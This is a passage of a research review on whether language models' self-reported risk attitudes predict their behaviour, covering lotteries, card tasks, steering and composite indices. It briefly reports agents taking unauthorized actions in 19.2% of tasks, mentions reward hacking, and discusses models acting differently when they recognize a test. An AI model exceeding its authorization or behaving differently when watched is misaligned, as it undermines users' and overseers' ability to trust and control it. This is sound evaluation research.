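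Someone choosing between models A and B only needs self-reports and task scores to agree across models, so that the model that describes itself as more cautious also takes fewer risks on the task. But a developer who tells A that it is a cautious assistant, and expects it to act like one, needs the two measures to agree within that model, so that its behavior changes when its self-description does.

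### Surveys and lotteries across 29 models

Fish and colleagues correlated each of their eight tests with the other seven across the 29 models that passed their checks. The surveys correlated with the dilemma tests, though less strongly than tests of the same type did with each other, and the lotteries correlated with neither. Correlating the scores that the researchers list for each model gives these figures for the surveys and lotteries:

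| | 53-question survey | Small lotteries | Large lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOSPERT | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| 53-question survey | | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| Small lotteries | | | 0.17 |

With so few models, only the correlation between the two surveys clearly differs from zero. About half the models had the same score on the small lotteries, so those scores could hardly have correlated strongly with any other measure. The large lotteries separated the models, but their correlation with DOSPERT has a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.40, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. People were not much more consistent than the models, as Fish and colleagues' regressions on 254 participants imply a correlation of about 0.17 between DOSPERT and the small lotteries.

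The figure of 0.03 hides a large difference between two developers.

| Developer | Models | Average DOSPERT score | Average premium on large lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 | 3.16 | −0.14 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 2.97 | −0.41 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 2.58 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2.52 | −0.22 |
| Google | 6 | 2.38 | −0.34 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 2.20 | −0.26 |

The Grok models from xAI score high for risk-taking on both tests. All seven Claude models score above average on DOSPERT, but six of them are more cautious than average on the large lotteries, and the three most cautious of all 29 models are Claude models. The correlation between the two tests is 0.38 without the Claude models, −0.30 without the Grok models, and 0.06 without both groups. Subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores gives a correlation of −0.02, so there is no general link among models from the same company.

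Claude Opus 5 reported more willingness to take risks than it showed in a choice task. When asked how likely it would be to go whitewater rafting at high water, it chose 5 out of 7, close to Grok 4.20's 6 and far from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1. But when a user had to choose between a sure $30,000 and a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average, Opus 5 and Gemini recommended the sure amount, while Grok recommended the gamble.

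Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's DOSPERT score reflects openness to new experiences, while its lottery score reflects caution about money. But they got similar results with only DOSPERT's financial questions, which are about betting and investing. A model that was cautious about money should have answered those cautiously.

The two tests also differ in who bears the risk. The DOSPERT prompt asks for the model's own preferences, while the lottery prompt asks for advice about a user's money. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Opus 5 became more cautious when a human received the payoff, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not change. Such differences between models would alter their ranking. But the recipient can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models were relatively bold on the dilemmas, which also ask for advice, as well as on DOSPERT.

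### Giving a model a personality

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They first checked whether ordinary variation in each model's answers to personality questionnaires predicted that model's behavior in five tasks, including the Columbia Card Task. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. This was a weak test, because a model with unchanged instructions describes itself in much the same way each time, and most of the remaining variation is random.

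They then changed the self-description deliberately. Some prompts gave the model a personality high in self-regulation, meaning that it controls its impulses and sticks to its goals. In people, this trait goes with taking fewer risks. The researchers tested whether a model's scores revealed that the persona was present:

log-odds(persona present) = constant + β × score

Each additional standard deviation in score multiplies the odds by e^β. Self-reported self-regulation predicted the persona, with β between 2.2 and 2.9 across three ways of writing the persona, which multiplies the odds by about 9 to 18. The number of cards turned over did not significantly predict the persona in any of the three versions. Its β was between −0.14 and 0.20, which multiplies the odds by 0.87 to 1.22.

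However, the persona was about self-control, and a self-controlled player isn't necessarily timid. Such a player might calculate the best number of cards to turn over, and so turn over more than someone who stops out of nervousness. Other personas have changed choices, such as the high- and low-openness ones that Hartley and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet. Han and colleagues therefore showed only that one related trait failed to carry over into one game. A persona about risk itself might carry over better.

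### When the questionnaire primes the game

Broad personality questions may also be poorly suited to predicting behavior in a specific task. In people, a stated intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47, while broad traits rarely correlate with specific acts at more than 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the card game itself. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1.

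Each model rated how far it intended to follow a loss-averse or gain-seeking strategy in the game, and then played. The researchers repeated this under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave 54 pairs of intention and play for each model. They correlated intention with play within each model and averaged the correlations across models.

The average correlation was 0.22 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.30) when the questions and the game were in the same conversation, and 0.12 when they were in separate conversations. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The best of the traits they tried correlated with card play at only 0.06 in the same conversation, which is not distinguishable from zero.

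A model's self-report and task score can agree because of priming if both come from the same conversation. A language model bases each new answer on everything in the conversation so far. If it has already said it intends to play cautiously, that statement works like an instruction and makes cautious play likely, even if the model had no tendency toward caution beforehand. This agreement disappears in a new conversation, so it is weak evidence of how the model will behave for a customer whose conversation doesn't include the questionnaire.

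The clearest evidence of priming in this study comes from a test of sycophancy, or giving in to other people's opinions. Each model judged a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree, and answered again. Intentions and behavior correlated at 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation and at −0.07 when they were measured in separate ones. Models almost never gave in after questions about relying on their own judgment, but several of the same models gave in most of the time in a fresh conversation.

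For card play, the drop from 0.22 to 0.12 is consistent with priming, but it could also be chance, because the interval around the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.26. Some of any priming might also come from the questions rather than the model's answers, since the questions name a strategy before the model responds. A researcher could separate these effects by replacing the model's recorded answer with its opposite before the game starts. If play then followed the altered answer, that would show that the answer primes play.

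Noise also lowers these correlations. Between the two set-ups, self-reports about the card game correlated at only 0.23 and card play at 0.41. If we treat those figures as reliabilities, even a perfect link between intention and play would produce a correlation of at most √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31, across separate conversations. The observed 0.12 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.39. These estimates are rough, because moving the questionnaire may have changed the model's behavior as well as adding noise, but 0.12 is still poor evidence that intentions and play are unrelated.

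Personas give researchers more real variation to study. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions that differed in occupation, background and personality. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the model-task combinations, but the link between intentions and card play did not detectably change. This extends the result from Han and colleagues to a wider set of characters and to questions about the game itself.

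The researchers still see a use for self-reports in choosing between models. They report that differences in self-reports across their 11 models correlate with differences in behavior. This finding is about their tasks in general, not card play specifically, and a correlation across 11 models is very uncertain. It still shows why agreement across models and agreement within a single model need separate tests, since a questionnaire could help a buyer rank models but be useless for tracking changes in any one of them.

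### Steering a model from the inside

A prompt leaves text in the conversation that the model may treat as an instruction. Kocielnik and colleagues avoided this in October 2026 by using activation steering. Each layer of a language model represents every word or piece of a word in the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model works. Researchers can add the same direction while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game, without adding anything to either prompt.

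To build a direction, the researchers usually recorded a model's activations in a risk-seeking condition and in a cautious one, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1, which gives v. They then changed the activations h in the middle layers to

h + α·σ·v

Here σ is how much the activations normally vary along v, and α is the dose, which was 1 in the main experiments. The researchers repeated this with a minus sign, and the swing is the difference between the two resulting risk scores. Because any push disturbs a model a little, they also tried eight random directions in each model. They counted a swing as an effect only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean of the random swings.

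The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured behavior with the card and balloon tasks, and self-report with DOSPERT and a Big Five questionnaire. They compared nine methods for building a steering direction, in four groups. In the table, each case is one method in one model on one task or questionnaire. Task instructions have twice as many cases for self-report as for behavior because the researchers wrote one version for each task and tried both on each questionnaire.

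| Source of the direction | Methods | Contrast | Effects on behavior | Effects on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Taking or avoiding risk in the game | 11 of 16 cases | 24 of 32 cases |
| The model's own choices | 2 | Rounds where the model would go far or stop early | 16 of 16 cases | Typically no larger than random |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 3 | A bold or a cautious person | 0 of 40 cases, together with the Big Five profiles | 31 of 40 cases, together with the Big Five profiles |
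| Big Five profiles | 2 | Personality types, with no mention of risk | See above | See above |

Steering directions derived from descriptions of a person changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed their play but had little effect on their self-reports, with a median swing of 42 random standard deviations on behavior and 1.8 on self-report. Together, these results rule out the explanations that the games were too insensitive to respond to steering or that the trait directions were too weak to affect anything.

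Larger doses didn't close the gap. At up to eight times the usual dose, the trait directions' average effect on behavior stayed within 1.3 random standard deviations. A few individual cases crossed the threshold, but not all in the same direction. Steering Qwen toward risk-taking made it more cautious in the card task.

### Checking what the directions carry

The different groups of directions came from different moments in the models' processing. The researchers recorded most of the trait directions while the models read unrelated text, and the instruction and choice directions at the point of decision. That difference alone might explain why only the latter affected play. To check, the researchers gave the models the same descriptions and instructions as ordinary prompts, which involve no recording, and calculated how much of the total change was in behavior:

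behavioral share = change in behavior / (size of change in behavior + size of change in self-report)

The median share was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for trait descriptions, the same order as with steering. The exact shares are less informative than their order because a step on a questionnaire and a step in a game are not the same size.

This check also weakens the claim that self-descriptions do not affect behavior. Three trait descriptions, used as prompts in four models, shifted play toward more risk in all 12 combinations. Prompts had about 11 times as much effect as steering at the usual dose. A prompt to act like someone who bets large sums on long shots is partly an instruction about how to play, which may be why it worked where steering did not. If a developer puts such a description in a system prompt, it may change behavior somewhat, but the questionnaire will exaggerate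 the change.

Task instructions were the only source that moved both self-report and behavior, which at first looks like evidence of a shared attitude. But one instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction might only carry a preference for large numbers. The researchers built 12 further directions for surface cues of this kind, such as quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them. For a single cue direction q of length 1, this means replacing v with

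v − (v·q)q

where v·q is how far v points along q. Without the cues, task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behavior (95% interval 18% to 47%), and what remained did not exceed the random threshold at any dose. Directions from the models' own choices kept 74%. The correction may go too far, because naming a larger number is how a player takes more risk in these games. Removing "large numbers" could remove part of the attitude along with the shortcut.

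Directions from the models' own choices had a different weakness in that they hardly worked outside the game they came from. In the other game, they kept an average of 7% of their effect (95% interval 3% to 13%). For example, one direction from card choices produced a swing of 0.85 in the log-odds of turning over more than half the cards. For a model that starts at even odds, that is a swing from about 40% to about 60% in probability. In the balloon task, the same direction produced a swing of 0.12, or roughly 48.5% to 51.5%.

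This is striking because both games ask for a single number in advance and reward going further until something goes wrong, so a single attitude behind both should have carried over. But the directions may not represent an attitude. The researchers contrasted card rounds in which the model would turn over many cards with rounds in which it would turn over few, and a sensible player turns over more cards when there are fewer loss cards or larger gains. The direction could therefore represent a judgment that the odds are good in the card game. There is no reason to expect that judgment to affect the balloon game, even if the model has a single attitude to risk.

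The directions that moved behavior were also nearly at right angles to those that moved self-report. When the researchers removed everything a behavior direction shared with the self-report directions, the behavior direction kept at least 92% of its effect on average. In most attempts, they could push reported and actual risk-taking in opposite ways by combining both kinds of direction.

### What steering adds to the evidence from people

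In people, the evidence that tasks and questionnaires disagree comes from comparing individuals, and a weak correlation could come from noise or from a sample of people who are too alike. Steering tests causation within a single model by applying a known change and measuring its effect on both scores. The researchers read these scores from the model's probabilities, so the same condition gives the same score every time. Random error therefore can't explain why trait directions moved one measure and not the other in these four models.

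However, the models are small, and outside researchers can't easily extend the method to frontier models, because steering requires access to activations that the companies behind those models don't share. The researchers also read each answer before the model had written any reasoning, which might connect a self-description to a choice. For example, a model might write that it was careful with money and then stop at five cards because of it. Each game involves only one decision, with no feedback and no chance to change course. An agent that manages a budget for a month makes many decisions and sees the results, and nobody has steered a model during a task like that.

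### The task, the questionnaire or the trait

When a task and a questionnaire disagree, the task may be flawed, the questionnaire may be flawed, or there may be no single trait for them to measure. The evidence for each explanation differs.

The small-stakes lotteries can hardly rank models, whatever the questionnaires measure. They correlate at only 0.17 with the large-stakes lotteries, so a result from one set doesn't show how models behave on lotteries in general.

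The Big Five questionnaire is reliable but unsuitable for predicting card play. When the 11 models had personas, their answers to different questions about the same trait were about as consistent as people's, so noise in the answers doesn't explain why the traits failed to predict the number of cards. The questions are about being talkative or organized, for example, which has little to do with a card game.

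DOSPERT scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the other survey, which could come from their shared format. But models with higher DOSPERT scores also give riskier written advice, which has no rating scale, so DOSPERT seems to measure something real about the models that lotteries miss. That would be a reason to use it for some purposes, but not as a substitute for a behavioral task.

The strongest evidence against a single trait comes from comparing tasks with each other rather than with questionnaires. Steering hardly carried over from one game to another, and the tasks that Ouyang and colleagues gave to 50 models correlated at only 0.16 on average. This evidence comes mostly from small or older models, and Sun and colleagues found better agreement between tasks in five of six newer ones. The result from Fish and colleagues is also inconclusive, since it is compatible with a true correlation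 of up to about 0.4 between DOSPERT and the large lotteries.

Training may also link self-report and behavior in a way that steering does not. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. When Ouyang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful and honest, its self-rating and its bets both fell. So a change in a model's questionnaire answers after training could be a useful warning that its behavior has changed too, even if changing the answers directly has little effect on what it does.

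Most comparisons so far change both the format and the subject. They compare a rating of skydiving with a choice about money, or a personality profile with a card game. A better test would keep the subject fixed. A researcher could ask a model how likely it would be to take a 1% chance of $10 million over a sure $30,000, and then offer it that choice in a separate conversation. If the models' ratings matched their choices, the usual disagreement would come mainly from asking about different things. If they didn't match, the models' descriptions of themselves would be a poor guide to their choices even on the same gamble.

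## Predicting what a model does outside the test

For anyone who uses risk scores, the most important check is predictive validity, or how well a score forecasts behavior outside the test. A developer who wants to let a model manage a budget needs a score that forecasts how the model will handle it, whether that score reflects an attitude or a calculation. A high reliability coefficient doesn't help if the score fails to do this. Predictive validity is also the hardest check to run, because someone has to observe the conduct that the score should forecast, which psychometricians call the criterion.

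For a fair check, the behavior that the score is meant to predict must differ in format from the test, and researchers should measure it in a separate conversation to avoid priming. They also need to distinguish risk-taking from incompetence, since a model may lose money because it misread a balance sheet. The score should predict the behavior better than information available without running the test, such as the name of the company that made the model.

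### Advice on real dilemmas

Fish and colleagues chose advice as their criterion. They took one set of dilemmas from two public collections of chatbot conversations. From 898,550 English prompts, they kept the 135,333 that most resembled questions such as "What should I do?". A language model then picked out 6,610 that asked for advice about something risky, and another kept the 143 that asked for an opinion and had several reasonable answers. The researchers chose the final 26 by hand.

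The 254 participants who supplied the other set each wrote two dilemmas. One was thinking of paying to retrain for a new career, which might turn out well or waste time and money. The researchers excluded people who appeared to have pasted their text or written it with AI.

The scores for written advice, which come from an AI judge's comparisons of pairs of answers, follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which

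P(A's advice is riskier than B's) = σ(score of A − score of B)

On the dilemmas participants wrote, GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice (a score of 0.65) and GPT-5.6 Sol the most cautious (−0.74). Given these scores, the judge should call GPT-4.1's answer riskier than GPT-5.6 Sol's about 80% of the time, ignoring ties.

The models also rated how strongly they preferred Grok 4.20's advice to GPT-5.6 Terra's, on a scale from −2 to 2. All 29 models preferred Terra's more cautious advice on average, with a mean score of −1.35. People rating advice on their own dilemmas averaged −0.45.

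### What the questionnaires predicted

A model one point higher on DOSPERT's 7-point scale rated Grok's advice 0.53 points higher relative to Terra's (95% interval about 0.19 to 0.87). For written advice, the scores that Fish and colleagues list give a slope of about 0.46. At that slope, if two models differ by one point on DOSPERT, the judge should call the higher-scoring model's advice riskier about 61% of the time. No slope for lotteries differed reliably from zero.

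People showed part of this pattern. Their DOSPERT scores predicted which advice they preferred, with a slope of 0.17. But when another 293 people wrote advice on other participants' dilemmas, the writers' DOSPERT scores did not predict how risky their advice was.

The paper describes the questionnaires' predictive power as "amplified" in models. That may be right, but the interval for the slope in people runs from about 0 to 0.34, and the difference between the slopes for people and models falls just short of significance. Correlations are even harder to compare, because each person rated advice on only two dilemmas, while each model rated advice on all 508.

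The effect is also small in practical terms. In a separate analysis, the share of answers recommending the riskier course of action rose by 5.1 percentage points for each extra DOSPERT point. The models with the highest and lowest DOSPERT scores are 1.28 points apart, which implies a difference of about 6.5 percentage points.

Correlating the scores listed for the 29 models shows how much the result depends on the set of dilemmas.

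| Test | Written advice, participants' dilemmas | Preferred advice, participants' dilemmas | Written advice, chat logs | Preferred advice, chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSPERT | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 53-question survey | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Small lotteries | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Large lotteries | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

With 29 models, a correlation must be about 0.37 or higher to be significant, and none of the correlations for the chat-log dilemmas is close to that. There are only 26 of these dilemmas, but noise is probably not the whole explanation. Written-advice scores on them correlate at 0.79 with scores on the participants' dilemmas, so both sets measure much the same tendency. The paper's main regressions use only the participants' dilemmas.

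On that set, the result held under three versions of the prompts and at medium and high reasoning levels. At the lowest reasoning level, DOSPERT still predicted which advice a model preferred but no longer clearly predicted how risky its own advice was. Large lotteries did not predict advice under almost any combination of prompt and reasoning level. Adding the small lotteries to DOSPERT raised the share of variance explained in preferred advice from 27.8% to 28.0%.

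Two of the seven newer models had failed the screening checks. For the other five (the Terra and Sol versions of GPT-6.1, the Haiku and Sonnet versions of Claude 5.5, and Gemini 4 Argon), Fish and colleagues predicted the advice scores from DOSPERT alone, and the actual scores fell loosely along the original trend line. Predicting scores for new models is a better test than refitting the old data, but all five come from companies that supplied most of the original models.

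### Whether the company's name predicts as well

A model's developer alone accounts for about 78% of the variance in preferred advice across the 29 models and about 41% of the variance in written advice. DOSPERT scores account for 28% and 15%. Grouping the models by six developers would explain about 18% of the variance by chance, but even allowing for that, the developer predicts preferred advice better than DOSPERT does.

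Much of the questionnaires' predictive success comes from the Claude models, which score high on DOSPERT and give or prefer relatively bold advice. Without them, DOSPERT's correlations with written and preferred advice both fall to about 0.2. Subtracting each developer's average leaves a slope of about 0.1 for preferred advice (95% interval −0.4 to 0.6) and 0.7 for written advice (−0.2 to 1.5). DOSPERT may therefore help predict which of two models from the same company will write bolder advice, but 29 models are too few to tell.

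The AI judge is a smaller problem. When the researchers compared its verdicts with those of the people who wrote the dilemmas, it matched them exactly in 66% of cases, against 39% expected by chance. Most of the mismatches involved a tie, and the judge named the opposite answer as riskier in only 8% of cases. Random errors mostly cancel when each model's score rests on many comparisons. Two further AI judges ranked the models almost identically (correlations of at least 0.96), but this is only partly reassuring because all three may make the same systematic errors, which don't cancel.

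The judge could also have mistaken a blunt tone for risky advice. To check, the researchers reduced each answer to its recommendation, such as quitting a job or keeping it, and scored the models again. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.89 on the participants' dilemmas.

DOSPERT's questions are almost certainly in the models' training data. This probably doesn't explain the result, because models that merely recalled typical human answers would all score alike. But a company could easily train a model to answer the 30 published questions cautiously without changing its advice, and a buyer relying on DOSPERT would not notice. Newly written questions about other activities would be harder to train for.

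Questionnaires about related traits have predicted advice less well. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models endorsed thinking before acting but often recommended impulsive actions. Fish and colleagues' result can still hold, because a questionnaire can rank models correctly even if all of them give more impulsive advice than their answers suggest.

### Why steering gave a different answer

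When Kocielnik and colleagues steered a model toward a risk-taker's personality, its questionnaire answers changed but its card play did not. This seems to conflict with the link between questionnaires and advice, but the two studies addressed different questions.

Fish and colleagues compared finished models, while the steering experiments changed one model at a time. Training could lead a model both to describe itself as bold and to give bold advice, without either causing the other. Its self-description could then predict its advice, even if changing the self-description didn't change the advice.

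The two studies also measured different behaviors. Advice about a career or a marriage is close in subject to DOSPERT, whereas a card game states its odds and payoffs. The lotteries in the comparison of 29 models most resemble the card game, and neither task was related to the questionnaires.

Model size and reasoning may also matter. The steered models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning. Most of the models that gave advice are much larger and reasoned first, and the link with written advice faded when they reasoned least. Steering a small model while it writes advice on the same dilemmas would help separate these explanations. If its advice changed, the type of behavior would be the main difference.

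### From advice to effort

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' stated preferences carry over into their behavior, beyond the advice they give. The preferences were about organizations and other possible recipients of donations, not about risk, but the study shows where stated preferences can fail to predict behavior.

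Researchers asked five unnamed frontier models from two companies to choose between pairs of 72 recipients and to rank 36 of them directly. The two methods gave almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers measured four kinds of behavior in separate conversations, which rules out priming.

| Behavior | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
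| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five models |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | More accurate for preferred recipients in two models, no clear benefit in the other three |
| Completing multi-step tasks to win money for a recipient | No detectable relation in any model |

Even in the two models that answered more accurately for preferred recipients, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred. The multi-step tasks, which involved web research and cybersecurity puzzles, could not have revealed an effect that small. For preferred and disliked recipients alike, each model attempted the research tasks 1,325 times and the puzzles 400 times. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 percentage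 points on the research tasks and 10 on the puzzles. Slama and colleagues also urge caution about this null result.

These tasks also gave preferences little room to affect behavior. Asking which charity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should support. On a reading question, a preference can only change how much effort the model makes, and training to be helpful may suppress that effect. An agent managing a budget has real choices to make, so its preferences could matter more. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

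Other studies find that preferences measured by direct questions only partly predict behavior in other settings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), preferences fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind, but the paper reports a gap between those preferences and behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to direct questions to predict the final round of several games, when the models had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with, which is also the payoff in most risk tasks.

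### Predicting right answers

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained statistical predictors of which questions a model would answer correctly. They first used 18 ratings of the abilities each question required, then added ratings of the propensities that might affect the answer. They measured accuracy as the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5.

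On six existing tests, including the SAT and LSAT, researchers added ratings for risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering without knowing. The predictor's accuracy on tests it had not seen in training rose by an average of 0.019 across 12 models (p = 0.007). When it had trained on questions from the same tests, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

The study gives no separate figure for risk aversion, but an experiment on 360 reading questions provides indirect evidence. Adding ratings for answering without knowing raised accuracy by 0.016 to 0.019 on average, depending on how the researchers prompted the models. Adding three more propensities, one of them risk aversion, then changed it by between −0.014 and +0.004. That isn't surprising, since the questions tested whether a model would admit that it couldn't answer.

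More importantly for a risk score, the added ratings describe the questions, not the models. Knowing how far a question invites caution or boldness helps slightly with prediction, but that doesn't show that a model's own measured risk aversion predicts its results.

### Conduct of agents

Agents raise the most serious concerns about risk-taking, but the evidence on them is the most limited. No study seems to have compared models' risk scores with how often they exceed their authority or exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task (reward hacking). Mikaelson and colleagues intend their test suite for choosing and assessing agents, but they leave both comparisons to future research.

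The closest evidence comes from training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. They specified the degree of caution with a formula for the certainty equivalent of a gamble X:

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)]

E is the average over the possible payoffs. With α at 0.01 per dollar, a gamble with even odds of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the model, so it should turn down the gamble for a sure $39 but not for a sure $37.

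The researchers trained the models on open-ended situations, then tested them on gambles in several new formats. In one, the model had to act through a software tool instead of choosing a letter, and in another, the decision was part of a larger task. Across four such formats, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice an average of 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on lottery questions. For the two Gemma models, training on lottery questions worked as well or better.

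A trained attitude to risk can therefore carry over from open-ended discussion to a tool call. But in the tool call, the model is still choosing between gambles with stated stakes. The benchmark in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) labels its options "cooperate" and "rebel", although no model in it actually cooperates or rebels. In one item, "cooperate" is an 86% chance of $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000, and "rebel" is a 78% chance of $890,000 and a 22% chance of the same loss. Researchers still need to test whether a model that picks "cooperate" would also obey its overseers.

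The training also led all four models to express a stronger preference for immediate rewards, and it made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every gamble close to the intended switching point. A model could therefore get a better risk score after training but make worse choices elsewhere.

The rate at which agents take unauthorized actions is a suitable criterion, and it has already been measured. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that in 19.2% of tasks, agents did something their user had not authorized. The rate varied between models, and the researchers judged it separately from whether the agent finished the task, which helps separate boldness from competence. Someone could give the same models a set of lotteries and DOSPERT and check whether either predicts these violations.

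Measures of risk propensity may only weakly predict how often agents overstep. The agents overstepped about as often when doing so could directly harm safety or privacy as when it couldn't. An agent that was weighing risks should have held back more when harm was possible, so many violations may come from misreading the user's instructions. In that case, even a perfect measure of risk propensity would not predict them.

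### Models that recognize a test

A model's awareness of being tested can make its score a poor predictor of its conduct, even when the test measures something real. A small-stakes lottery looks like a textbook exercise, and a model that recognizes it as one may answer more cautiously than it would act at work. If every model shifted by the same amount, the scores would understate how much risk each model takes, but the ranking would stay the same. Some models may be better than others at spotting a test, however, which could change the ranking. The criterion used to validate the test can have the same weakness. If a model recognizes both the questionnaire and a simulated office as tests, its cautious answers in one will match its cautious conduct in the other, and neither will predict what it does for a customer. Fish and colleagues note that this problem is harder to detect in models than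 in people, because the boundary between the laboratory and real life is less clear for a model. Their dilemmas may reduce the problem, since real people wrote them, but only records of what models do in ordinary use would avoid it.

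## Building and reading a composite risk index

A single risk test predicts little about other behavior, so a researcher might combine several into one number, a composite index. Averaging works well when each test is a noisy measure of the same attribute, because the noise partly cancels. But risk tests for language models often disagree even after researchers average away most of the noise. A combined score can then be misleading, depending on what the researcher wants it to represent.

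### Traits and exposure

One kind of index, such as an intelligence test, estimates a shared underlying trait. The test's designers assume that one ability affects the scores on vocabulary, puzzles and arithmetic, so those scores must correlate, and replacing one puzzle with another shouldn't change what the total means.

The other kind of index summarizes exposure, meaning how much risk a model takes across a chosen set of situations. A consumer price index is similar. Rents and bread prices don't have to rise together for the index to be useful, but the result depends on which items statisticians include and how they weight them. Psychometricians call a trait index "reflective" and an exposure index "formative".

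Mikaelson and colleagues measured certainty equivalents for three recipients of the 20-token gamble. The table combines them in three ways to show how much the weights can matter.

| Weights | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| 90% for a human, 10% for another AI | 8.13 | 7.90 |
| 80% for itself, 10% for each of the others | 9.03 | 9.37 |

With equal weights, the models tie. Kimi K3 is more cautious if most decisions are for people, and bolder if most are for itself. The right weights depend on how the developer will use the model, so no statistical method can determine them. A company that sells financial advice could weight each type of decision by the money at stake.

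### The reliability of a trait index

For a trait index, the standard check is how much of the total comes from what the measures share. Suppose a researcher standardizes k measures, so that each has a variance of 1, and adds them up. If the average correlation between two measures is r, the variance of the sum is

k + k(k − 1)r

If one trait affects every measure equally, it contributes k²r of that variance. Dividing the trait's contribution by the total gives

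reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the formula that predicts the reliability of an average of repeated answers, except that r is now the correlation between different tasks.

| Number of tasks | Average correlation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.77 |

A composite index of five tasks that correlate moderately is more reliable than one of 20 tasks that barely correlate. The three behavioral tasks that Ouyang and colleagues gave to 50 models had an average correlation of 0.16, which gives a composite of the three a reliability of 0.36. A researcher would need 21 such tasks to reach 0.8.

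### Why a high value does not prove a single trait

The formula uses only the average correlation, so very different patterns of correlation can give the same result. Suppose an index has three tasks about money and three about health. Tasks on the same subject correlate at 0.7, and tasks on different subjects don't correlate at all. The average over all 15 pairs is 0.28, and the reliability is 0.70. An index can therefore have respectable reliability while mixing two unrelated traits. A model that takes risks with money but avoids them with health would get a middling score that describes neither tendency.

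Adding near-copies of a task also raises the reliability figure. Suppose a researcher has five tasks that correlate at 0.1 and adds five rewordings of one of them. The six versions correlate at 0.9 with one another and at 0.1 with the other four tasks. The average correlation rises to 0.37 and the reliability from 0.36 to 0.85. But the index now mostly measures the reworded task, correlating at 0.94 with the average of its six versions.

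The two surveys that Fish and colleagues gave to 29 models correlate at 0.80, so an index combining them has a reliability of 0.89. Adding both sets of lotteries to the index lowers the average correlation between measures to 0.06 and the reliability to 0.20. A researcher who published only the survey index could report excellent reliability, even though the surveys may agree partly because they share a questionnaire format.

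For an exposure index, this formula is the wrong check. It treats everything specific to one task as error, but an exposure index is meant to include those differences. The relevant question is whether the index would come out the same if the researcher repeated the tests. If the errors in the components are independent, the error variance of a weighted average is

w₁²e₁² + w₂²e₂² + …

where each w is a weight and each e is the standard error of that component. An index of unrelated tasks can therefore be very repeatable. If two standardized tests correlate at only 0.03 but each has a retest reliability of 0.95, their average also has a retest reliability of about 0.95. As a measure of a shared trait, its reliability is 0.06.

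### Different models with the same score

DOSPERT and the large-stakes lotteries correlate at only 0.03 across the 29 models. To combine them, a researcher would first convert each score to standard deviations above or below the mean across models. The mean DOSPERT score is 2.67, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so Claude Opus 5's score of 3.08 becomes (3.08 − 2.67)/0.31, or +1.32. On the large-stakes lotteries, the mean premium is −0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so Claude Opus 5's premium of −0.43 becomes −0.92.

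| Model | DOSPERT | Large lotteries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
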